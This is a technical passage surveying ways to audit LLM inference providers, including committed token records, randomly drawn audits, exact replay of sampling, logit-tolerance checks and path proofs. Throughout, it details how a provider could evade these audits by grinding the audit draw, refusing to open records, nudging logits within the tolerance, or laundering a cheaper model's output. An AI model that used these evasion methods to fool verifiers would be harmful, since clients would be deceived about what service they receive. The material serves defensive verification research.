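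*Seal, Then Sample* combines fixed and random checks in the same way. It divides the computation into parts and always proves the ones that touch the prompt and the answer. In its test with a 70-billion-weight model, it also proved 3 of the other 161 parts, chosen at random. If one of those 161 parts were false, this would catch it with a probability of 1.9%, and proving 20 of them would raise the probability only to 12.4%. A stronger proof for each part wouldn't help, because most parts would still go unchecked. With a 1.9% chance of being caught, a provider would be deterred only by a penalty of about 54 times its gain from cheating.

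The same system can pack twelve requests into one proof, which takes about a sixth as long as twelve separate proofs. But the twelve requests then share one random draw of checks, so the provider faces one chance of detection instead of twelve, however many clients the draw covers.

### Where the positions come from

If the client is the auditor, it can send a random nonce after receiving the receipt. Both sides then compute Hash(root ‖ nonce ‖ 1), Hash(root ‖ nonce ‖ 2) and so on, converting each hash into a position until they have 60 distinct positions. The security proof in *TensorCommitments* likewise requires the verifier to draw its challenge with fresh randomness after the commitment is fixed.

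Converting the hash to a position can favor some positions over others. If the software divided a single byte of the hash by 100 and used the remainder to pick one of 100 positions, each of the first 56 would come up 1.5 times as often as each of the others. With 64 bits, as in *Seal, Then Sample*, the difference is negligible.

A nonce from the auditor is not enough if other people rely on the result, because an auditor who wanted to help the provider could try many nonces and send one that avoids the false records. Replacing the nonce with the first value a public beacon publishes after the commitment removes this choice.

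*VeriLLM* doesn't need a beacon because it derives the positions from a hash of all the machines' roots. But the last machine to post already has all the other roots, so it can predict the draw. It can vary a harmless digit in its own data, compute the draw each time, and post a root that gives a favorable draw.

*VeriLLM* also describes a version that avoids this. The scheduler, which assigns the work, feeds the posted roots into a VRF, and nobody can compute the result without the scheduler's secret key. But *VeriLLM*'s threat model allows for a dishonest scheduler, which could tell the last machine the results for different roots and let it search for a favorable one again. Drawing the audit from a beacon value that appears after the last root would be safer.

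### Grinding the draw

The provider could also derive the positions by hashing only its own root. This is called the Fiat–Shamir method. The hash replaces the auditor's challenge, so no auditor has to send a message, and anyone can check the draw later. But the provider can compute the draw before it publishes the root. If the draw includes a false record, the provider can change one salt to get a new root and a new draw, and repeat this until the draw includes no false records.

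With 1,000 records, changing one record's salt requires recomputing one leaf and the ten hashes above it, plus a few more hashes to choose the positions to audit. If 50 records are false and the audit opens 60, a draw misses all the false ones 4.2% of the time, so the provider needs about 24 tries to get such a draw. With 200 false records, it needs about a million tries, which take roughly a hundredth of a second at a billion hashes a second. The provider can therefore almost always avoid detection, even though a single random draw would almost certainly find a false record.

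*Seal, Then Sample* measures this attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The attacker fabricated one intermediate value, which made the parts of the computation before and after it false, and then committed to new versions of that value until the draw avoided both parts. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because the attacker didn't have to run the model again. As a control, the experiment fixed the commitment and drew a sample from each of 2,000 different challenges, as a beacon would.

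| Parts drawn out of 25 | Chance that one draw finds a false part | Average tries until a draw misses both | Draws that missed both when the commitment came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.11 | 91.2% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.35 | 75.5% |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.64 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 65.0% | 3.00 | 33.9% |

With ten parts, the attacker needed three tries on average and never more than 16 in 200 trials, so every attack succeeded within about 0.2 seconds. In the control, only about a third of the draws missed. Its challenges were numbered text strings, so the experiment confirms the formula but doesn't test a working beacon. A provider using a tree of ordinary hashes could grind much faster, because most of the 12.5 milliseconds was spent on a slower kind of commitment.

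### Who witnesses the order

A client that audits its own replies knows that it had the root before it sent the nonce, but anyone else has to trust the client about that. A beacon alone doesn't prove that the root came first, because a provider could take last week's beacon value, try different roots until one suits it, and claim to have published that root before the value came out. A third party therefore has to record when the root arrived.

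*Seal, Then Sample* assigns this task to an outside service, which must also accept only one root per request and count retries as the same request. Otherwise the provider could register many roots before the beacon value appears and later present the one with the audit draw most favorable to it. The paper's software accepts an outside challenge but doesn't include such a service.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes NoCherry, a working design for private datasets, such as secret test questions, that would work equally well for token records. The data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers, and each server signs a receipt with the arrival time. The beacon publishes a value every three seconds. If the commitment names round 100 as current, every server uses the value from round 102 for the draw, and a server that receives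 the commitment too close to round 102 must reject it. The order of commitment and draw is reliable if at least one of the required servers is honest and its clock is accurate to within a second.

Fixing the round in the commitment ensures that all the servers use the same beacon value. Otherwise, a commitment that reached one server just before a beacon value and another just after it would get two different draws, and the data holder could pick one. In 630 trials with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the intended round. But quite a few honest submissions arrived too late. In one set-up, only 39 of 70 immediate submissions succeeded at all three servers, because the source for the current round often lagged. An audit of token records could use a later round, since an extra ten seconds hardly matters once the client has its reply.

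NoCherry also limits each agreed name, such as a request number, to one commitment. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are bad and the draw selects 100. A data holder with one attempt escapes detection 35% of the time. Without this limit, a data holder that made five secret attempts and showed the best would escape 88% of the time. The auditor asks the servers directly which commitment they hold under the name, so the data holder can't hide an attempt by withholding the receipts.

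### When the provider refuses to open

The provider sees which positions were drawn before it opens any records, so it can refuse the audit whenever the draw includes a false one. If refusals had no consequences, a provider with 50 false records among 1,000 could avoid ever failing an audit by refusing 96% of them and passing the rest.

*Seal, Then Sample* lets the service that uses it decide what happens when a provider refuses to open a record. NoCherry treats a selected item without an opening as a failure, and token audits should do the same. If the provider opens 59 of 60 selected records, the auditor should count the missing one as false. This is harsh on an honest provider that has lost a disk, but the auditor can't tell a lost record from a hidden one.

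An honest provider may also have a temporary outage, so the deadline should leave time for several attempts. Every attempt must cover the same positions, because a new draw would give the provider another chance to avoid the false records. A dishonest client could claim that an opening never arrived. If the challenge and the encrypted opening both pass through the witness, the witness can confirm whether the provider answered in time without seeing the records. *VeriLLM* has the machines post their commitments on a blockchain, where everyone can see a missed deadline. Each machine also puts down a deposit and gets it back only some time after leaving the network, so it can't escape a pending dispute by leaving.

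### Opening enough records to survive grinding

FlashProve-Next takes a different approach. In its standard mode, the draw follows from the provider's own commitments, so no witness has to record the order, but the proof checks so many samples that grinding no longer helps. Song chose the 105 samples for each of its three pools so that 2^64 tries would have at most a 2^−40 chance of succeeding. With k samples from a pool that is half bad, this requires

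2^64 · 2^−k ≤ 2^−40,

or at least 104 samples. More generally, if a share σ of the pool is bad, one sample misses it with probability 1 − σ, and Song's figures correspond to

k = 105 / (−log2(1 − σ)),

rounded up.

| Smallest bad share covered by the guarantee | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Proving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
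| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The allowance of 2^64 tries includes new salts, new commitments, and proofs that the provider starts and abandons. That many tries would be feasible if each took only one hash, since a thousand graphics cards computing a billion hashes a second each would finish in about seven months.

FlashProve-Next can also take its seed from outside. Song then allows for only 2^30 tries and accepts a 2^−20 chance of success, which cuts the total to 153 samples, or 51 per pool. Part of this saving comes from the weaker target. With the original target of 2^−40, the same calculation gives 71 samples per pool, a third fewer than without the outside seed.

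Song says that a provider could keep its cheating just below the default threshold of one half and still pass on every response. But his formula for detection implies that one bad sample is enough to fail a proof. If so, a provider with 49% of a pool bad would pass only about once in 2^102 tries, because the draw would have to miss everything bad.

Grinding helps a provider hide smaller bad shares. If 10% of a pool is bad, 105 samples miss all of it about once in 64,000 tries, so a provider will almost certainly be caught on a single try but will soon succeed by grinding. With all 2^64 tries, it could pass the audit with about a third of the pool bad.

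Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money affect more of the computation. When he quantized all the matrix multiplications, 68% of the computation fell outside the tolerance by his simplest count. A provider that mixed two models to stay below the threshold would have to keep both in memory and would save at most half.

One trick saves much more computation while leaving few errors to find. The provider processes the earlier tokens normally through the first few layers, then replaces their intermediate values with zeros, so the later layers have almost nothing to compute for those tokens. Song estimates that doing this after the sixth layer of an 80-layer model would avoid 92% of the computation for the affected tokens, while only about 4% of the whole computation would count as bad. He excludes this trick from his guarantee as exotic, and nobody has measured how it affects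 the quality of the replies.

A single draw of 105 samples would include some of that 4% about 98.6% of the time, but a provider that can grind would need only about 73 tries to get a draw that misses all of it. With an outside seed and one allowed attempt, 51 samples would catch the cheating 88% of the time. For cheating on this scale, a seed that the provider can't predict protects the client better than doubling the number of samples.

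## Opening the records and comparing them with a rerun

Once the draw has fixed the positions, the provider sends the chosen records with their salts and Merkle paths. The auditor then goes through four checks:

1. It hashes each record with its salt, follows the path upwards, and compares the result with the root in the receipt. It also compares the digest of the preceding tokens with the client's own copy of the prompt and the reply.
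2. It derives the random numbers from the seed and the counter, applies the sampling rule to the recorded logits, and checks that this gives the token in the text. If a draft model proposed the token, the auditor also recomputes the acceptance bit.
3. It runs the advertised model once over the prompt and the finished reply, which gives it its own logits at every position.
4. It compares the recorded logits with its own and accepts differences small enough to come from rounding.

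Checking the hashes and the sampling before rerunning the model saves work, because those checks take a fraction of a second on a laptop, while the rerun needs the model's weights and usually a graphics processor. If a record doesn't lead to the root, the provider never committed to the logits in it, so there is no point in comparing them with the rerun. The rerun covers all positions in one pass, so checking 60 records from one reply takes hardly more computation than checking the last one alone.

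The replay in step 2 has to give the same answer on every machine, which ordinary code doesn't guarantee. Two math libraries can give exponentials of the same logit that differ in the last digits, and two sorting routines can put equal logits in a different order. Song avoids both problems in FlashProve-Next. The software subtracts each logit from the largest one, multiplies the difference by 4,096, divides by the temperature and rounds down. At temperature 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0, 4,096 and 8,192. The software uses a committed table to convert these numbers to whole-number weights, and everything after that is integer arithmetic. The top-p filter finds a minimum weight and keeps every token that reaches it, so tied tokens are all kept or all dropped and the software never has to sort them.

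### Why the exact and the tolerant check stay separate

Rounding can explain small differences between the auditor's logits and the recorded ones, but it can't explain a wrong token in the replay, because the replay starts from the provider's own numbers.

If the auditor allowed a tolerance on both the logits and the random number, the two tolerances would add up. In the three-token example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, A's stretch of the line ends at 0.665. A tolerance of 0.01 per logit lets the provider move that end to 0.670. If the auditor also accepted random numbers up to 0.01 outside a token's stretch, the provider could justify A for any u up to 0.680.

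Exact replay is also much better at finding rare errors. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the logits 1% of the time and pick one of the two most likely tokens at random. They had no recorded logits, so they had to judge the tokens against a rerun. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most rounding noise, their standard score missed the bug when the honest runs came from different hardware. A score that counted only the largest deviations detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. With recorded logits, the token would be inconsistent with the record at about one position in 200, since the random pick is correct about half the time. An auditor who opened 600 records would have a 95% chance of finding such an inconsistency.

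### Moving the logits within the tolerance

A dishonest provider can still exploit the tolerance for the logits to change the selected token. Suppose that u is 0.667 and the rerun gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the correct token is B, but the provider prefers A. It records the logits as 2.004, 0.996 and −0.004. These give A a probability of 0.66702, so the exact replay selects A. Each recorded logit differs from the rerun by 0.004, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the record passes every check.

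The provider can do this only when u falls near a boundary. Raising one token's logit by ε and lowering all the others by ε increases that token's probability p by about 2εp(1 − p). With a tolerance of 0.01, the end of A's stretch can lie anywhere between 0.661 and 0.670, and the end of B's between 0.908 and 0.912. Together these windows cover 1.2% of the line, so in a reply with 500 tokens like this one, the provider could choose between two tokens about six times. If a verdict depended on a single token with two equally likely values, the provider could choose the verdict in about 1% of replies. Under Gumbel-max, it can swap two tokens if their scores, including the noise, differ by less than 0.02. In the earlier example B led A by 0.69, so no swap was possible.

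The auditor can't prove manipulation from one such record, but it can count how often the recorded token differs from the one the auditor's logits would give. If honest machines differ by about 0.001 per logit, rounding can change the token in only about a tenth as many cases as the tolerance allows. After enough records are opened, the mismatch rate would reveal a provider that changed the token whenever the tolerance allowed, but not one that did so only occasionally.

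Rinberg and colleagues describe a finer measure, the fixed-seed posterior, which is the probability that honest rounding noise leads to each token when the seed stays the same. At u = 0.70, B has nearly all of the probability. At u = 0.6652, almost exactly on the boundary, A and B are about equally likely. At u = 0.667, A would require rounding errors about four times the usual size, all in the right direction, so an auditor who uses this measure can treat A as suspicious even though the logits are within the tolerance.

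The best remedy is to reduce the noise, which allows a smaller tolerance. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving engines vLLM and SGLang have adopted routines whose results don't depend on the batch. *LLM-42* lets the server generate tokens by the usual fast method, then checks them with a deterministic computation and rolls back if the two disagree. *MarginGate* (2026) runs the deterministic check only when the two highest logits are close. Under greedy decoding, this made whole replies reproducible with checks at 18.6% of steps on Llama 3.1 8B and 15.1% on Qwen2.5-14B. Although the tokens are reproducible, the logits recorded at the skipped steps would still contain rounding noise, so the auditor would still need a tolerance for them.

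### Judging many small distances together

IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, counts how often the served run and the rerun differ by a large amount, instead of setting one limit for every logit. It measures the difference as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two runs' probabilities. For logits of 2, 1, 0 and a rerun of 2.001, 0.999, 0, the distance is 0.0004. For the smaller model, with logits of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.3, it is 0.32. The reference run uses 32-bit arithmetic and follows the same tokens and expert choices as the served run.

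The auditor in this scheme never sees the logits. The provider commits to them while serving and later proves four facts:

- The tokens and other discrete choices follow from the committed logits.
- The reference logits come from the full-precision model to which the provider committed.
- The text and the billed token count agree with those choices.
- The reported distribution of distances is correct.

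The first fact corresponds to the exact replay, and the fourth supplies the numbers for the tolerant comparison. The third is meant to catch inflated token counts. Guo and colleagues treat such padding as a form of model substitution, because a model with extra steps that do nothing is a different model. For that reason, they ran no separate experiment on it.

The tests covered four models, with 500 prompts each from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which contain factual questions. The honest server used 16-bit arithmetic. One dishonest server used 8-bit arithmetic, and another replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8-billion-weight version, or Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B. The auditor flags a reply if the share of distances above a threshold t₁ exceeds a second threshold t₂. With t₁ at 0.1 and t₂ at 2%, for example, the auditor would flag a 400-token reply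 if more than eight distances exceeded 0.1.

To set the thresholds, the provider runs the honest model and the 8-bit version on 200 separate prompts from each dataset. For each t₁, the auditor takes the largest t₂ that flags at least 5% of the 8-bit replies. It then picks the pair with the lowest estimated false-alarm rate.

| Advertised model | Distances above 0.1, honest | Distances above 0.1, 8-bit | Distances above 0.1, smaller model | 8-bit replies flagged | Smaller-model replies flagged |
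|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

The ranges cover the three datasets. Large distances are at least 28 times as common in 8-bit replies as in honest ones, but most 8-bit replies still pass because the thresholds are strict. Strict thresholds help avoid accusing honest providers, but they make a dishonest reply less likely to be detected on its own.

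### How many requests to audit

A low detection rate is tolerable if the auditor can send many requests. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and the auditor detects a share d of those, the number of audits needed to leave only a probability η of missing everything is

N = ln η / ln(1 − αd).

For α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, this gives 2,994 audits. The number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves. With a detection rate of 42%, the lowest that the table lists for a smaller model, 70 audits would be enough. If the provider cheated on only 1% of requests and the detection rate stayed at 1%, the auditor would need about 30,000 audits, although the provider's savings would be a tenth as large.

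Because even rare false alarms add up over thousands of audits, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only if at least four replies fail. They estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 honest replies fails, so the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider on a given day is below one in ten million. If a provider cheated on 10% of its replies and audits caught 1% of those, it would be rejected on about 35% of days, and its chance of going a month without rejection would be about two in a million.

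But none of the honest replies in the experiment failed, so Guo and colleagues extrapolated the false-alarm rate by fitting a statistical model to the largest distances and estimating how often an honest reply would exceed the threshold. Zero failures in 6,000 honest replies (1,500 for each of four models) rules out only false-alarm rates above about 0.05%. At that rate, an honest provider would be rejected on about one day in 15. A larger test on honest servers should therefore come before any penalties.

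During normal service, recording and committing reduced throughput by 0.3% for the two dense models and by 0.9% to 1.0% for the two mixture-of-experts models. Checking one request took 400 to 900 times as long as serving it, because the reference model ran on an ordinary processor. Guo and colleagues consider the checking time negligible because they assume that fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. At 3,000 audits a day, that assumption holds only if the provider serves more than 300 million requests a day. With 3 million, the checks would take at least 40% as much machine time as the service, though on cheaper machines.

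The paper's prototype relies on trusted hardware, despite the paper's claim to avoid it. The reference run takes place in an Intel TDX enclave, a protected region of the processor, so anyone relying on the result has to trust that enclave. A cryptographic proof could replace the enclave but would take far more computation.

### What a rational provider would record

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save or make money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't distinguish an auditor from a client. They also exclude attacks that require more computation than honest service. These assumptions suit a company cutting costs, but not an intruder who wants to alter particular answers.

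According to an appendix, a provider with a fixed amount of compute cannot make up logits that are closer to the reference than those of the best model it can run. If it could, the method of fabrication would itself be a better model within the same compute limit, which contradicts the assumption that the provider was already using the best one.

The argument doesn't account for the difference between writing a text and scoring a finished one. As in laundering, a provider can write the reply with a cheap model and run the advertised model over the finished text to get logits very close to the reference. It then has to alter the logits only where they would select a different token from the one in the reply, and keep the changes small enough to stay below the threshold. The proof is about the smallest possible distance, which the provider doesn't need to achieve.

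If t₁ is 0.1, the provider in the three-token example can move the end of A's stretch anywhere between 0.565 and 0.765 without the distance counting as large. The two models disagree at 37% of positions. The provider could justify the smaller model's token at 15% of positions, leaving 22% with a large distance. The auditor would still catch this substitution easily.

The attack would work better with a closer substitute. Suppose the 8-bit model puts a boundary 0.15 away from its correct place at some position. If the provider records the 8-bit logits, the distance is 0.15, which counts as large. If it records the advertised model's logits and shifts them only when necessary, it needs a shift above 0.1 for just 5% of the values of u, so large distances at positions like this one would become about 20 times rarer. If 8-bit generation takes half as much computation as honest service, the total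 including the prefill would be 70% to 83% of the honest amount, so the provider would still save some computation. This calculation is rough, and a test on real models would be needed to show whether the attack works.

The seed limits the attack somewhat. In the published algorithm, the server draws one seed for the whole reply after receiving the prompt, so it can try several seeds but can't pick a separate random number for each token. If the client also contributed to the seed, the server would no longer be able to choose among seeds.

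### Scoring tokens without recorded logits

An auditor can also compare the text directly with a rerun, provided that it knows the seed. Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. For each position, the auditor computes its own logits z, adds the Gumbel noise g from the shared seed, and finds the token t̂ with the highest score. If the provider returned the token t, the margin is

δ = (z_t̂ + T·g_t̂) − (z_t + T·g_t).

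In the earlier Gumbel example, the scores for A, B and C were 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. If the provider returned B, the margin is 0. If it returned A, the margin is 0.69, which is more than ordinary rounding would cause. A token that the auditor's top-k or top-p filter removes has an infinite margin, so the auditor caps all margins at a maximum value. It then averages the capped margins over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

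The table shows how well this worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each entry is the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
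| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, depending on the model, because language models often give one token nearly all the probability. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights after only two tokens, because activations differ even when the tokens match. Recorded logits should have the same advantage, although Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them.

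The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different kinds of chips. When the auditor and the provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it on all three models.

Which runs count as honest is partly a matter of choice. When an auditor using vLLM checked an honest provider running Qwen3-30B-A3B with HuggingFace software, the match rate was only about 95%. The average margin was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for a provider with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest group. A client might reasonably accept these runs, but an auditor who did so would have trouble detecting an 8-bit cache. The provider and the client should agree on the permitted software before the audit, because they can't settle this afterwards by choosing a threshold.

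Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They used greedy decoding, which needs no seed, and collected about half a million tokens from each service in November 2025. Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit model and the model with an 8-bit cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Such a test is useful for finding mistakes, but a dishonest provider could pass it by using the genuine model only for greedy requests.

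### Checking a path instead of rerunning the model

The methods so far require someone to run the whole model again. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the rerun with a few local checks. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and to every activation computed for a request. An activation depends on those in the layer before it:

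a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i),

where the w_ij are weights and φ is a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the two inputs are 3 and 4 and their weights are 2 and −1, the result should be 2. A recorded value of 2.5 would fail.

The auditor picks a random activation in the output layer and has the provider open it, along with its inputs and their weights. After checking that the inputs and weights produce the activation, the auditor picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer down, continuing until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated activations worked less well, because two models often differ mainly in their later layers, so a random check in an early layer tends to pass. Following a path from the output checks an activation in every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

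The security argument relies on trace separation, the assumption that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. If this assumption fails with probability ε₁, and the path test misses a clear difference with probability ε₂, a provider that uses another model goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

To test the assumption, Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5% on average. They passed both models' activations through the chat model's weights and measured how far apart the results were. Over 25 text sequences, the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. They also compared two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels. Over 176,100 paths through dog pictures, the smallest average difference was 0.070.

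They then tried to forge activations for the Llama chat model by numerical optimization. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones. In another attack, the provider swapped the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match, and the smallest difference was 0.031.

These results are indirect evidence for the protocol. The experiments measured the distance to the genuine activations, which an auditor doesn't have without a rerun. The auditor instead checks whether each activation follows from its inputs, and a forged trace could pass most of these checks while remaining far from the genuine one. The Llama comparison didn't include a quantized copy, whose activations would probably be closer to the genuine ones. The formula calls for equality, but Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a very strict threshold could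 reject honest runs because of floating-point errors.

A provider that changes as little as possible has a good chance of avoiding detection. If it alters one activation in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has at most a 1/4,096 chance of detecting the change. The auditor would need to check about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of detecting it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting against arbitrary cheating with language models. Their guarantee covers only a provider that runs another model and honestly records its activations.

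In return, the method is much faster than zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system. On one consumer graphics card, committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The path proof is larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights and activations. The work passed peer review for the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. The method checks the computation up to the logits, so an audit of sampled text would still need the exact replay.

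Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their results differ, the auditor searches for the first step where they disagree, halving the range each time. With a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, and the auditor then recomputes only that step.

### What a failed check can mean

A failed check tells the auditor that something is wrong, but usually not why. The table lists likely causes.

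| Failed check | Possible honest cause | Possible dishonest cause |
|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't lead to the root | Damaged storage, or software that encodes numbers differently | The provider changed the record after committing |
| The random number doesn't match the seed | The counter advanced differently after a restart | The provider chose a number to fit the token |
| Exact replay gives another token | A sampling bug, a different filter order, or another rule for ties | The provider altered the text or sampled from another model |
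| The acceptance bit is wrong | The server uses an approximate acceptance rule | The provider kept drafts without checking them |
| The token count exceeds the number of valid records | A logging error | The provider padded the bill |
| A few logits exceed the tolerance | Unusual rounding, or a different choice of experts | The provider moved the logits to justify particular tokens |
| Many logits differ slightly | Different chips or serving software | The provider quantized the model or its cache |
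| Many logits differ greatly | A different conversation template or model version | The provider used a smaller model or dropped part of the context |

For the first five rows, a single clear failure requires an explanation, because rounding in the model can't cause it. For the last three, the auditor should open more records and repeat the same prompt several times. Rounding noise that depends on the batch will vary between runs, while the wrong weights or the wrong template will produce much the same deviation each time. To distinguish a wrong template from a smaller model, the auditor can rerun the prompt with the template the provider says it used and check whether the difference disappears.
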